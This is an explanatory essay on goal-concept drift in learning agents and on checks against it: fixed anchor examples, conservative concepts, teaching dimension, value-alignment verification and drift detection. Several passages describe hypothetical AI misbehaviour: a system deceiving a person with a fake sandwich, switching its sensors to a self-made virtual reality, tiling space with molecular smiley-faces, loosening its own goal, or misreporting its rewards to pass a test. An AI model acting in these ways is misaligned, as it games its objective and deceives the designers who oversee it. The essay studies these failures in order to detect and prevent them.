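# Fixed anchor examples and conservative concepts as checks on goal-concept drift

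## How a learned goal can change its meaning, and two proposed checks

Goal-concept drift is a problem for artificial agents that learn from examples what their goals refer to. A designer who wants an agent to make screwdrivers will struggle to define a screwdriver exactly, so they show the agent some screwdrivers and some other objects and let it work out the category. The agent then makes things in that category. If it keeps learning, what the category covers can change, and the agent will make the new things as competently as it made the old ones. Two ideas from AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems act as their designers intend) could serve as checks. One is to compare the category with a fixed set of labelled cases. The other is to keep the category so narrow that it includes only things close to approved examples.

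### The parts of such an agent

An agent of this sort has a world model, a goal concept and a planner. The world model is the agent's learned account of what exists and how it behaves. It estimates the state of the world from camera images and other readings, and it describes each case by a set of internal features, called its representation. The goal concept is the learned category that the agent's goal refers to, and it determines what counts as achieving the goal. The planner uses the world model to predict the outcome of each available action, then picks the action whose outcome scores best under the goal concept.

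Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), wrote down a simple goal with this structure. Their paper is a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and the goal is to put a sandwich in a room. A person places a sandwich there while the system observes, which gives the designers a state G in which there is certainly a sandwich. A learned map φ turns any state s of the world model into a short list of numbers, its features. The score of a state is then

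U(s) = −‖φ(s) − φ(G)‖,

which is minus the distance between the features of s and the features of G. A state whose features match those of G exactly scores zero, the highest possible score, and every other state scores below zero.

The system learned φ, and φ alone determines whether a state counts as containing a sandwich, since the formula has no term for bread.

### Drift, refinement and a changing world

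A goal concept can stop fitting the world even if the concept itself doesn't change. Taylor and colleagues mention spammers who adapt their messages to spam filters, and they imagine an army that disguises its tanks after learning that the other side has deployed a tank recogniser. Such changes in the world are called data drift here. Machine learning researchers usually call them "concept drift", which is confusing in this context because the learned concept hasn't changed.

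Refinement is a change that brings the goal concept closer to what the designers meant. Suppose the sandwich system puts a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and tricks the person in the room into pressing the button that signals food. The readings at that moment match those for a real sandwich, but they would differ later, since moving the camera would show the edge of the paper. Taylor and colleagues therefore think it plausible that a system which selects its features for predicting future observations would distinguish the fake from a real sandwich. The goal concept would then exclude the fake, as the designers would want.

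In goal-concept drift, learning also changes what the goal concept covers, but the new coverage departs from what the designers meant. The agent's own records may not show which kind of change has happened, because the agent may have become better at prediction in either case, and the designers' intention is outside the agent. A rule against any change in the concept would stop drift, but the agent would also keep counting the printed picture as lunch.

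### How learning alone can move a goal

Taylor and colleagues also consider a state in which the system has unplugged its camera and scale and connected itself to a virtual reality it programmed to produce the same observations as a real sandwich from then on. Features selected only for predicting observations need not distinguish this state from one with a real sandwich, so it may get the same score, even though the same training pressure ruled out the printed picture. As a possible repair, they suggest restricting φ to features that change slowly. Just before the switch, the system could still have looked around and found no sandwich, so the features at that moment should be far from those of a real sandwich, and slow features could not change that much in one step. They say the idea needs more theoretical and experimental work.

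They ask how to choose φ well. An agent that keeps training is in effect choosing φ again and again. For example, suppose the features of a tool are the shape of its tip, the shape of its handle, and the base-10 logarithm of its length in millimetres. The reference object is a 200 mm screwdriver. A perfect 2 mm copy differs from it only in length, by log 200 − log 2 = 2, so the copy scores −2. Now suppose length almost never helps to predict anything, and further training drops it to make room for more useful features. The copy's distance from the reference falls to zero and its score rises to the maximum, even though the formula, the reference object and the instruction to make screwdrivers have not changed. Ordinary screwdrivers still count as screwdrivers, and hammers are still excluded.

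Drift can also begin in the goal concept itself. If the agent refits the concept to cases it has labelled on its own, each doubtful case it accepts becomes evidence for accepting the next one.

This is worse than an ordinary error because the agent may gain from it by its own standard. If an agent has a false belief about where the steel is, it will go there, find none, and have a reason to correct the belief. A loosened goal concept produces no such failure. In the toy case, a copy one hundredth the size in every dimension needs a millionth of the metal, so the steel in one ordinary screwdriver now yields a million successes. More generally, widening the set of outcomes that count can never lower the best score the agent can reach. Whether an agent would try to loosen its goal concept depends on whether it scores its future by the concept it has now or by the one it will have then.

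### Two checks on a screwdriver

In another example from the 2016 agenda, Taylor and colleagues imagine showing a system 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 of other things, in the simplest case as detailed 3D scans, and then telling it to make screwdrivers. They want it to make fairly average ones, even though tiny ones may be cheaper and easier to produce.

Those 20,000 objects can also serve as anchors, which are cases whose correct labels the designers fix in advance and use to check or fit the goal concept. After each round of learning, the designers can run the old scans through the current concept and check whether the labels have changed. If an object once labelled a chisel is now labelled a screwdriver, something has gone wrong. A held-out anchor is used only for testing, while a training anchor is reused in training to keep the concept from changing. Using the same case for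 both works badly, because agreement on a case that training has just enforced is weak evidence about any other case.

Even held-out cases can mislead. *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) retells a story, possibly a legend, about US Army researchers who trained a neural network on 100 photographs, half of camouflaged tanks and half of empty forest. The network correctly sorted another 100 photographs that they had held out, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. In both sets, the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the forest photographs on sunny ones, so the held-out test had the same gap as the training data. The 20,000 anchors would miss the toy screwdriver in the same way, unless one of them happened to be a tiny screwdriver labeled "no".

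Conservatism checks whether a new case is close enough to the approved ones. A conservative concept is a fairly simple concept that covers the approved examples and as little else as possible. *Conservative concept boundary*, a page on Arbital, an online reference work that covers alignment, illustrates this with numbers. In its example, 3, 5, 13 and 19 are in the category and 4, 14 and 28 are not. "All odd numbers" fits and is simple, but it also covers −1 and 9 to the power 999. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" fits and covers nine numbers. "Primes between 3 and 19" is slightly more complicated and covers seven. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" covers the least, but it is a list with no simple rule behind it.

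Both extremes fail for the screwdriver task. According to Taylor and colleagues, the simplest description of a screwdriver may include many edge cases, meaning things that meet the letter of a concept but are unlike its ordinary instances. The narrowest description admits only the 10,000 objects that the system saw, and the system can't copy any of them to the precision of the scan, so it could never make a new screwdriver. The system needs a concept between these, one that permits the next ordinary screwdriver and excludes the 2 mm one. That concept will still make mistakes. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the written version of a talk by Taylor, says that the system may reject some good sandwiches, which is a better mistake than accepting a toxic one.

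### The dispute over smiling faces

The worry behind both checks goes back to an argument about rewarding machines for human smiles. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, distrusted written laws for machines because he could imagine a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. He proposed giving machines values instead. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their source of reward.

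In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence with such values would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces. Hibbard replied in a mailing-list message, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that was more accurate than any human and would not be fooled. His *Reply to AIRisk*, from the same year, called the scenario contradictory because it needs an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face.

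Yudkowsky (2006), replying on the same list a day after Hibbard's message, said the problem applied to supervised learning in general. A young AI cannot make molecular smiley-faces, so it never receives a "not a smile" label for one. By the time it can make them, they vastly outnumber its programmers' frowns. He set out the logic more fully in *Magical Categories*, where the training data are three smiles labelled positive and eight other items (frowns, cats, a boat, a car) labelled negative. Later the AI meets eleven new items, two of them molecular smiley-faces. One concept counts the molecular faces as smiles and another does not. Both agree with every label given so far, so which one the AI learns depends on how it generalises.

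Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails because a system can distinguish two things perfectly and still count both as examples of the same concept. As Yudkowsky points out, someone sorting artworks might well say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, though she is only paint. Hibbard's claim that even a simple network can learn the distinction once someone supplies the labels is stronger. Current language models also make the distinction readily when asked in words, which is evidence against the expectation that a learner will settle on the crude concept. But a model's world model may accurately represent what people mean by "smile" while its planner uses a looser concept, and the dispute over goals is about the concept the planner uses.

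Yudkowsky added a case that keeping the concept stable would not fix. Even if the AI learned exactly which facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles, it could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles. The anchor examples would correctly show no change, because the designers' mistake was picking the wrong concept at the start.

Hibbard's revision is the most instructive part of the exchange for understanding drift. He complained that Yudkowsky was attacking an idea he had abandoned, and quoted his own 2004 paper. It said that supervised learning could produce static recognisers of human happiness, but that it would be safer to let them keep learning because the world is changing, especially under the influence of machine intelligence. This argument from data drift led him to propose that agreement from the people whom the system currently recognises as human would reinforce its idea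 of happiness, and happiness under that idea would reinforce its behaviour. Yudkowsky answers in *Magical Categories* that the AI would mass-produce whatever its concepts count as programmers saying "yes, that's happiness". Continued learning can therefore keep a concept from becoming outdated but also let its meaning drift. An anchor would supply an example with a fixed label, which Hibbard's revised loop lacks because both who counts as a person and what counts as agreement are open to revision.

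In Arbital's smiling-faces example, a concept that is conservative as well as simple might require smiles on actual human heads experiencing pleasure, which rules out tiny molecular smiley-faces. An AI that also planned conservatively might administer heroin, an existing drug, rather than invent a new one. The page claims only that this is closer to the intended goal than tiny smiley-faces, not that it solves alignment.

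The 2016 agenda lists conservative concepts as one of eight research problems and treats it as a problem about edge cases. Taylor and colleagues start from computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that if an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimiser will often push the rest to extreme values. MIRI's *New paper* post, which announced the agenda, gives the example of a cooking robot that finds the fridge understocked and has to decide whether the cat is food. One approach would have the robot stop and ask. A conservative robot would assume that cats aren't food, because underestimating what counts as food is the safer error. According to the post, nobody yet knows how to formalise this reasoning, and Taylor and colleagues are unsure whether conservative concepts form a natural category at all.

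In all of these examples the concept stays the same. The danger comes from optimisation pressure, the strength of the search for the option that scores best under a given concept. Extending conservatism to drift over time requires a measure of closeness that stays fixed while the world model learns, which the edge-case problem assumes. Once the world model no longer represents length, the 2 mm screwdriver counts as being as close as possible to the approved examples.

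## How far a set of labelled cases fixes a concept

Two concepts can classify every labelled case the same way and still classify the next one differently, as the dispute over smiles showed. Anchors are labelled cases, so they have the same limit. The version space is the set of all concepts under consideration that match every label given so far. Each new label removes any concepts that don't match it. The labels fix the concept once only one is left. Until then, the agent could have learned any of those remaining.

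### The number example worked through

Four concepts fit the seven labels in Arbital's number example ("yes" for 3, 5, 13 and 19, "no" for 4, 14 and 28). The labels of three more numbers would tell them apart:

| Concept | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All odd numbers | yes | yes | yes |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | yes | yes | no |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | yes | no | no |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | no | no | no |

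No two rows are the same. A designer who can choose each question after seeing the previous answer needs only two labels. They ask about 9 first, then about 21 if the answer is yes or 7 if it is no.

All four concepts exclude every even number, so adding a million even anchors would not rule out any of them. The size of an anchor set is therefore a poor guide to how far it narrows down the concept.

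A fifth concept is odd numbers from 3 to 19, plus everything above 1,000. It matches "odd numbers from 3 to 19" on every number up to 1,000, including 7, 9 and 21. An anchor at 1,001 would separate the two, but a concept that instead adds everything above 2,000 would still fit all the anchors. Whatever anchors the designer picks, one of them is the largest, and some concept goes wrong only above it.

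Such an odd rule fits the labels, though a sensible learner's preferences would probably exclude it. Without a preference among concepts, or a limit on which ones are possible, labels give no information about unlabelled cases. Suppose any set of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 could be the concept. Seven labels settle seven numbers and leave 993 open, so 2^993 concepts remain (a 299-digit number). Exactly half of them include any given unlabelled number, so the labels give no reason to include or exclude it.

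### How many labels a class of concepts needs

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked how few labels are enough when a helpful teacher picks them. They start from a class C of concepts. A teaching sequence for a concept c is a list of labelled cases that c agrees with and no other concept in C does. The teaching dimension of the class is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for whichever concept is hardest to teach:

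td(C) = max over c in C of ( min over τ in T(c) of |τ| ),

where T(c) is the set of teaching sequences for c, and |τ| is the number of labels in τ.

The teaching dimension of the four concepts in the table is 2, because two of them need two labels each. The other two need only one. A "yes" for 21 singles out all odd numbers, and a "no" for 7 singles out the bare list. If the class also includes concepts that differ from "odd numbers from 3 to 19" only above some number, and that number can be arbitrarily high, then no finite set of labels can rule them all out and the teaching dimension is infinite.

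The teaching dimension can be small when the class of concepts is restricted. Suppose d whole-number measurements describe a tool, and each concept in the class sets a range for every measurement. Each concept is then a d-dimensional box, and Goldman and Kearns show that the teaching dimension is 2 + 2d. The teacher labels two opposite corners "yes", so any box that fits the labels must contain the whole target. The teacher then labels one point just outside each face "no", so the box can't extend any further. Three measurements require eight labels and ten require 22, no matter how many values each measurement can take.

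Some classes that look simple need many more labels. One such class has a concept that includes every case and, for each case, another concept that excludes only that case. Each label rules out at most one alternative to the all-inclusive concept. If a cooking robot might have missed any one of 10,000 dishes, confirming that it counts them all as food takes 10,000 labels. Richer classes can need even more. Servedio (2001) showed in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* that the teaching dimension is exponential for a class of fairly short logical rules built from "and" and "or".

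These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because Goldman and Kearns require the labels to work for any learner whose concept fits them, so that the teacher and learner can't use the choice of cases as a secret code. A real learner prefers some of the fitting concepts to others and may need fewer labels. But the figures also assume that the teacher knows the target exactly and knows that the learner's concept belongs to the class. This is optimistic, since the designers of a learning agent can't be sure of either.

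### A short test that can certify an agent

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, show what becomes possible when the restrictions are strong enough. They wanted something like a driving test for robots, a short set of questions that shows whether any given robot's values match a human's. They describe each state s by k features, φ(s), and assume that the human's reward is a weighted sum of them:

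R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

The robot's reward is R′(s) = w′·φ(s), with the same features but possibly different weights. The robot is rational, meaning it always picks an action that maximises its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. It counts as exactly aligned if every way of behaving that is optimal under R′ is also optimal under R.

The tester first works out the best behaviour under their own reward. In each state s, they compare a best action a with an inferior action b. Let Φ(s,a) be the expected discounted total of each feature if the robot takes action a and then follows the human's best behaviour, and define Φ(s,b) in the same way. The robot's weights also favour a if

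w′·(Φ(s,a) − Φ(s,b)) > 0.

The tester stacks these differences as the rows of a matrix Δ and checks whether Δw′ > 0 in every row. Brown and colleagues prove that a rational robot that passes is exactly aligned in that environment. To find w′, the tester asks for the robot's reward in at most k well-chosen states and solves the resulting linear equations.

In one of their examples, a robot crosses a grid with a reward of 50 for a green goal square, −1 for a white square and −50 for a blue water square. The reward has three features, one for each colour, so asking for the robot's reward on one square of each colour gives all three weights. A tester who can only ask which of two routes the robot prefers needs two questions. One checks that the robot would rather reach the goal than visit more white squares, and the other checks that it would rather cross white squares than blue ones.

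The tester can't verify the robot exactly by watching what it does, unless the tester assumes more about how it chooses. A robot that picks at random among four actions, only one of which is right, has about a one in a million chance of passing ten checks. More checks reduce that chance but never bring it to zero.

The test also works only if the robot answers truthfully, since one that misreports its rewards can pass. Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the reward is linear in features the human and robot share. They defend this assumption by arguing that the features can be as complex as those of a neural network, that some robots can detect when they are missing a feature and ask about it, and that an approximate match may still give a useful test. In a driving simulator, their best tests were 100% accurate when a program played the human, and one used only six questions.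 A pilot test based on real people's preferences was 72% accurate.

A test that assumes the agent and the human use the same features can fail if the agent keeps learning. Suppose the agent's reward gains a term and becomes R′(s) = w·φ(s) + u·ψ(s), where ψ is a new feature that the tester doesn't know about and that is zero in every state they ask about. The agent answers truthfully and passes because its answers match the human's weights exactly. But its reward differs from the human's wherever ψ isn't zero, just as the fifth number concept differs only above 1,000. A lost feature is easier to catch because the tester knows to vary it. If the agent has stopped representing length, a question about a 2 mm screwdriver would reveal it.

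Brown and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't need linear features. The tester builds two artificial environments in which each state (apart from the best and worst) offers a choice between staying put and a gamble between the best and worst states. The odds are set so that the human would narrowly prefer to stay in the first environment and to gamble in the second. If the robot makes these choices in every state, its reward for each state must be close to the human's, once both are on the same scale. This takes only two queries, but each answer lists an action for every state, so the tester still has to cover every case.

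### Equal test scores with different concepts

Gaps in the labels would matter less if models reliably learned the intended concept anyway. Researchers can check this by training the same network several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and comparing the trained networks' outputs on unusual cases.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a final classifier and the order of the training examples. On ordinary held-out sentences, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

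The researchers then tested the copies on sentences where it is wrong to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such swaps, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the more successful copies as using syntax and the others as using something close to a bag of words, which ignores word order. Both concepts fitted the training labels, and random details of training determined which one each copy learned.

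D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argued that this problem is widespread. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. A model with the right concept would score just as well as the others, but training may or may not produce it. A misleading pattern in the data is a different problem. If doctors have drawn ink marks around the skin lesions they think are cancerous, any model trained for accuracy will learn to use the ink, and retraining won't help.

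Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, so the early data can't distinguish them. But at the peak, about 30% of the population has the disease in the first case and under 5% in the second.

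D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, with different random seeds (numbers that determine a program's random choices). Accuracy on the usual test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's score on the usual images did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones. Ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease also differed more from one another on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data.

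These are old models, and there is some evidence that larger ones are more consistent. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word predictions of language models trained with different seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more similar again more quickly, while the smaller models' never did. But agreement was less reliable for rare words and for content words such as nouns than for common words and grammatical ones. "Screwdriver" is a fairly rare noun, and if the same pattern holds for goal concepts, which the study didn't test, larger models may be less consistent about them than their average agreement suggests.

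Recent speech models trained on the same data still perform alike on similar recordings and differently on others. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six training runs of a speech recognition system built on a language model, differing only in their seed. On held-out recordings from the same source as the training data, their word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points. With a larger model, the ranges were 0.06 and 2.66 points. The Common Voice range may be narrower partly because there were only three runs of the larger model, and fewer runs tend to give a narrower range.

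*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a short exam may be a worse test for a model than for a person, because a benchmark designed for humans is valid for a model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the same ways humans do. People who can explain a concept correctly can usually apply it, so a few questions are enough to rule out the common human mistakes. A model may have other misunderstandings that these questions don't rule out. The paper reports high rates of such misunderstandings even in models that did well on standard benchmarks. Newer models may do better, but the argument about exams applies to them too.

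None of these experiments involved an agent pursuing a goal. The researchers chose the unusual cases, whereas a planner under strong optimisation pressure would search for the cases that score highest under its concept. The experiments may therefore understate how much a small difference between concepts would matter.

### Choosing anchors

A good anchor rules out a particular wrong concept. Goldman and Kearns show that finding the fewest labels that single out a concept is equivalent to the set cover problem. The designers list the rival concepts, note which ones each possible anchor would rule out, and look for the smallest set of anchors that rules out all of them. Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard in general, but repeatedly choosing the anchor that rules out the most remaining rivals gives a set whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. In the table, the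 anchors 9 and 21 are enough to distinguish "odd numbers from 3 to 19" from the other three concepts, because 9 rules out two of them and 21 rules out the third.

The set needs both "yes" and "no" anchors, because a concept that includes everything will pass if every anchor is a "yes", and a concept that includes nothing will pass if every anchor is a "no". In the BERT experiment, nearly all the copies did well on most types of test sentence where the right answer was "yes, this follows", as a program that always answered yes would. The large differences between copies appeared on sentences where the right answer was "no".

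Cases near the boundary are especially useful. Suppose each tool has ten on/off features and is a screwdriver if three particular features have the right values. Goldman and Kearns show that five labels are enough to identify such a rule. The designers start with a screwdriver and label it "yes". They reverse all seven irrelevant features and label the result "yes", which shows that none of the seven matters. Then they make three copies of the first screwdriver, change a different relevant feature in each, and label all three "no". D'Amour and colleagues call tests that compare a case with modified copies of itself contrastive evaluations.

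The 200 mm screwdriver and its 2 mm copy would make such a pair for length. The designers shouldn't choose examples too close to the boundary, though, because they need to be sure of each anchor's label. People may disagree, for example, about whether a 30 mm screwdriver should count.

Anchors should also come from situations the agent could bring about. Taylor and colleagues discuss active learning, in which a system asks people to label the cases that would best narrow down its version space. They note that the usual guarantees assume either very simple concepts or test cases that resemble the training cases, and the second assumption fails when the system's behaviour affects which cases it encounters. A possible remedy is to run the planner in simulation under several concepts that all fit the current anchors, and ask people to label the best outcome under each. In the toy screwdriver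 task, this would probably turn up the 2 mm screwdriver quickly. It would work only if the simulation represents the relevant differences and people can recognise them.

Adding "no" labels one danger at a time may never rule out every danger. In an example from Arbital, a system sees a burrito poisoned with botulinum toxin and labelled "no". It may still accept one poisoned with ricin, and a system that has seen both labelled "no" may still accept one containing radioactive iodine.

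Designers could also train several copies of the agent's goal concept and look for cases that the copies classify differently, since labelling such a case would rule out some of the copies. Taylor and colleagues describe a stricter method, KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which the system classifies a case only when all the plausible concepts agree on it, and otherwise asks a person. Its guarantees require the right concept to be among those under consideration, and in 2016 efficient algorithms existed only for simple classes of concepts. Agreement among retrained copies is weaker evidence, because they can all make the same mistake. All 100 BERT copies mislabelled the same 526 of the 9,815 ordinary test examples, although McCoy and colleagues think some of the official labels were wrong.

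## Detecting a changed concept with a fixed test set

Machine learning has many ways to detect that a classifier has stopped working, but researchers built most of them for data drift, where the world changes. When designers rerun their anchor examples after a round of learning, the examples are the same as before, so an alarm indicates that the classifier has changed rather than the world.

### Alarms for a changing world

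The simplest monitor counts mistakes. Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, assume that cases arrive one at a time and that the classifier labels each case before it learns the correct label. After n cases, let p be the share it got wrong. The standard deviation of that share is

s = √(p(1 − p)/n).

If the source of the cases doesn't change, a learner's error rate should fall as it sees more of them, so a clear rise suggests that something has changed. Their Drift Detection Method records p and s at the point where p + s was lowest, and calls these values p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, and raises the alarm when

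p + s ≥ p_min + 3s_min.

After an alarm, the learner drops its old model and trains a new one on the cases that have arrived since the warning. If the error rate falls before reaching the alarm level, the method treats the warning as false.

For example, suppose a classifier has made 20 mistakes in its first 1,000 cases, and p + s is now at its lowest. Then p = 0.02 and s = √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000), or about 0.0044. The warning level is about 0.029 and the alarm level about 0.033. If the world changes so that the classifier gets 10% of new cases wrong, p + s will typically reach the alarm level after about 120 more cases, including 12 mistakes. After 10,000 cases at 2%, the same change would take about 350 cases to detect, because the new mistakes are averaged with many more earlier cases.

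Comparing time windows avoids most of this dilution. ADWIN ("adaptive windowing") keeps a list of recent results and tries different ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, ADWIN drops the older part.

Gama and colleagues tested their method on artificial data whose rule changed at known points. In one dataset, the points on either side of a sine curve swapped labels after 1,000 cases. A neural network ended with an error rate of 48.9% without the method and 1.9% with it. On the one dataset they describe as changing gradually, the method lowered the network's error rate only from 23.3% to 22.5%. The method never raised an alarm on census data from a single point in time, where there was no change to detect.

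Both kinds of monitor need the correct label for every new case. Without labels, a monitor can still compare the cases themselves, and Kuncheva's 2008 overview of classifiers for changing data covers detectors for both labelled and unlabelled data. If a tool sorter suddenly starts receiving far more short objects, a monitor can detect this from the scans alone. But in the sine-curve dataset, the points come from the same square before and after the change and only their labels swap, so a test on the unlabelled points would not detect it.

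Retraining on recent data, the usual response to data drift, could make goal-concept drift worse. A spam filter should relearn from recent messages because it has to catch recent spam. But when an agent labels its own recent cases, the anchor examples have to take precedence over those labels if they conflict.

### When the classifier moves and the labels don't

Suppose an agent gets 20 of 1,000 anchors wrong before an update and 25 wrong after it. Because the anchors are the same 1,000 objects both times, at least five answers must have changed. If the classifier is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same answer to the same input, even one changed answer proves that the classifier has changed. If the 25 errors had instead come from 1,000 new cases, p + s would be about 0.030, enough for a warning but not an alarm.

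The number of flipped answers can be much larger than the change in total mistakes. If an update corrects all 20 old mistakes and introduces 25 new ones, the total rises by only 5, but 45 answers have flipped. Designers should therefore compare the answers case by case. A flip towards the fixed label may be refinement, and a flip away from it is a sign of drift, unless the label itself was wrong.

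A flip can happen because the world model describes the object differently or because the goal concept classifies the same description differently, and the flip alone doesn't show which. To catch both, the designers have to store the original scans and run them through the whole current system. If they store only the old features, they will miss a change like the one in the toy example, where the world model stopped representing length.

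### What a clean pass shows about untested cases

Designers need statistics only to infer what has happened to cases they didn't test. Suppose they draw n anchors at random from some source, and the new concept gives the wrong answer on a share d of the cases in that source. Each anchor has a probability of 1 − d of falling outside that share, so the probability that all of them pass is

(1 − d)ⁿ.

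| Share of cases that changed | 300 anchors | 3,000 anchors | 30,000 anchors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 74% | 5% |

To have a 95% chance of catching a change that affects a fraction d of objects, the designers need about 3/d anchors. If the 20,000 scans in the screwdriver example were all held-out random draws, the designers would probably catch any change affecting more than about 0.015% of such objects.

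The table gives the probability that a concept passes if it has drifted by a certain amount. The probability that a passing concept has drifted also depends on how often updates cause drift.

In the formula, d measures only disagreements on examples from the source of the anchors. If every anchor comes from a warehouse of ordinary tools and the new concept is wrong only about 2 mm copies, then d = 0 and the probability of a clean pass is 1, no matter how many anchors the designers draw.

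Even inside the source, d can be a poor guide to what the agent will do. If one object in a million is a 2 mm copy, 300 random anchors have a 99.97% chance of including none, while a planner looking for easy successes might make only those copies. A hand-picked 2 mm anchor would catch this change every time, but it couldn't be used to estimate how often the concept goes wrong elsewhere, so the designers need both random and hand-picked anchors.

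### How reuse wears out a test set

The formula also assumes that the anchors had no influence on the concept under test. This is true the first time the designers use them. But if a version fails, the designers will change something and test again, and after enough attempts a version may pass by luck.

Suppose the designers try 20 versions of the concept, each wrong on 1% of cases, and their errors are unrelated. Each version has a 5% chance of passing all 300 anchors, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If one does, the designers would deploy it even though it is no more accurate than the other 19.

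More anchors can compensate for this if the designers learn only whether each version passed. The chance that any of k bad versions passes is at most k(1 − d)ⁿ. For d = 1%, keeping this below 5% takes about 600 anchors for 20 versions and about 1,000 anchors for 1,000 versions. The number of anchors needed grows slowly because the designers see only "fail" until a version passes, which doesn't tell them how to fit the next version to these particular anchors.

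More detailed feedback makes the test set unreliable much faster. If the designers see which anchors failed and train on them, the next version may pass all 300 and still make nearly as many mistakes on other cases. Exact scores can also reveal the labels. Someone who knows the objects but not their labels can change one answer, see the score drop from 290 to 289, and conclude that the old answer was right. Repeating this for each object would recover every label.

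Automated training can gradually make the anchors less reliable as a test in the same way, even if no person looks at them, when it keeps whichever version passes. The designers can slow this by reporting only a pass or a fail, counting how often they use each set, and keeping some anchors in reserve for a final test. Once they have trained on an anchor, they need to replace it in the held-out set with a new one.

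### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A comparison of two versions of GPT-4 shows how a fixed test can detect a real change and still mislead people about what changed. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's average answer also shrank from 821 characters to about four, because the June version skipped the reasoning that the prompt asked for and often just answered "No".

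Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. They tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30, so that the models couldn't use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. They found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Even when the March version listed possible factors, it didn't check them. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that neither version could identify primes and that only the default guess had changed.

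The original test correctly detected a change in behaviour. But because the correct answer to every anchor was "yes", it couldn't distinguish a model that had lost the concept of a prime from one that had never used it and had switched to saying "no". Adding an equal number of composites would have fixed this, but total accuracy alone would not have shown the change. Both versions would have scored about 50%, even though nearly every answer had flipped.

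Chen and colleagues also compared answers case by case, using a measure they call overlap. On a set of 467 visual puzzles, GPT-4's score rose by about two percentage points from March to June, but this comparison revealed that the June version got some puzzles wrong that the March version had solved.

The change in their coding test is also easy to misread. The share of GPT-4's programs that an online judge accepted fell from 52% to 10%, probably because the June version put quotation marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. This was a real problem for anyone whose software used the code directly, but it was weak evidence about GPT-4's ability to program. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between a model's capabilities, which it mostly gets from its first and most expensive stage of training, and its behaviour, which later fine-tuning can easily change.

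### Prompts that detect any change at all

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed prompts to detect whether a company has changed the model behind its service. It looks for prompts, called border inputs, for which the model's top candidates for the next token (a word or part of a word) are almost equally likely.

The method depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses. Suppose two tokens have scores z₁ and z₂, and no other token comes close. At temperature T, the model picks the first with probability

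1/(1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₂)/T)).

If the scores are tied, the first token's probability is 50%. If an update then raises z₁ by 0.05, the probability rises only to 51% at T = 1, but to over 99% at T = 0.01, where even this tiny change is easy to detect. If the first token had already led by a full point, the model would have picked it practically every time at the lower temperature, both before and after the update, so the change would be nearly impossible to detect.

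Chauvin and colleagues find border inputs by sending short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get more than one answer. Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but the researchers found at least one border input for over 70% of 131 commercial services. They attribute this to rounding and to small differences between runs. They then send each chosen prompt 50 times to record its usual mix of answers, and later send it three more times to check whether the mix has changed.

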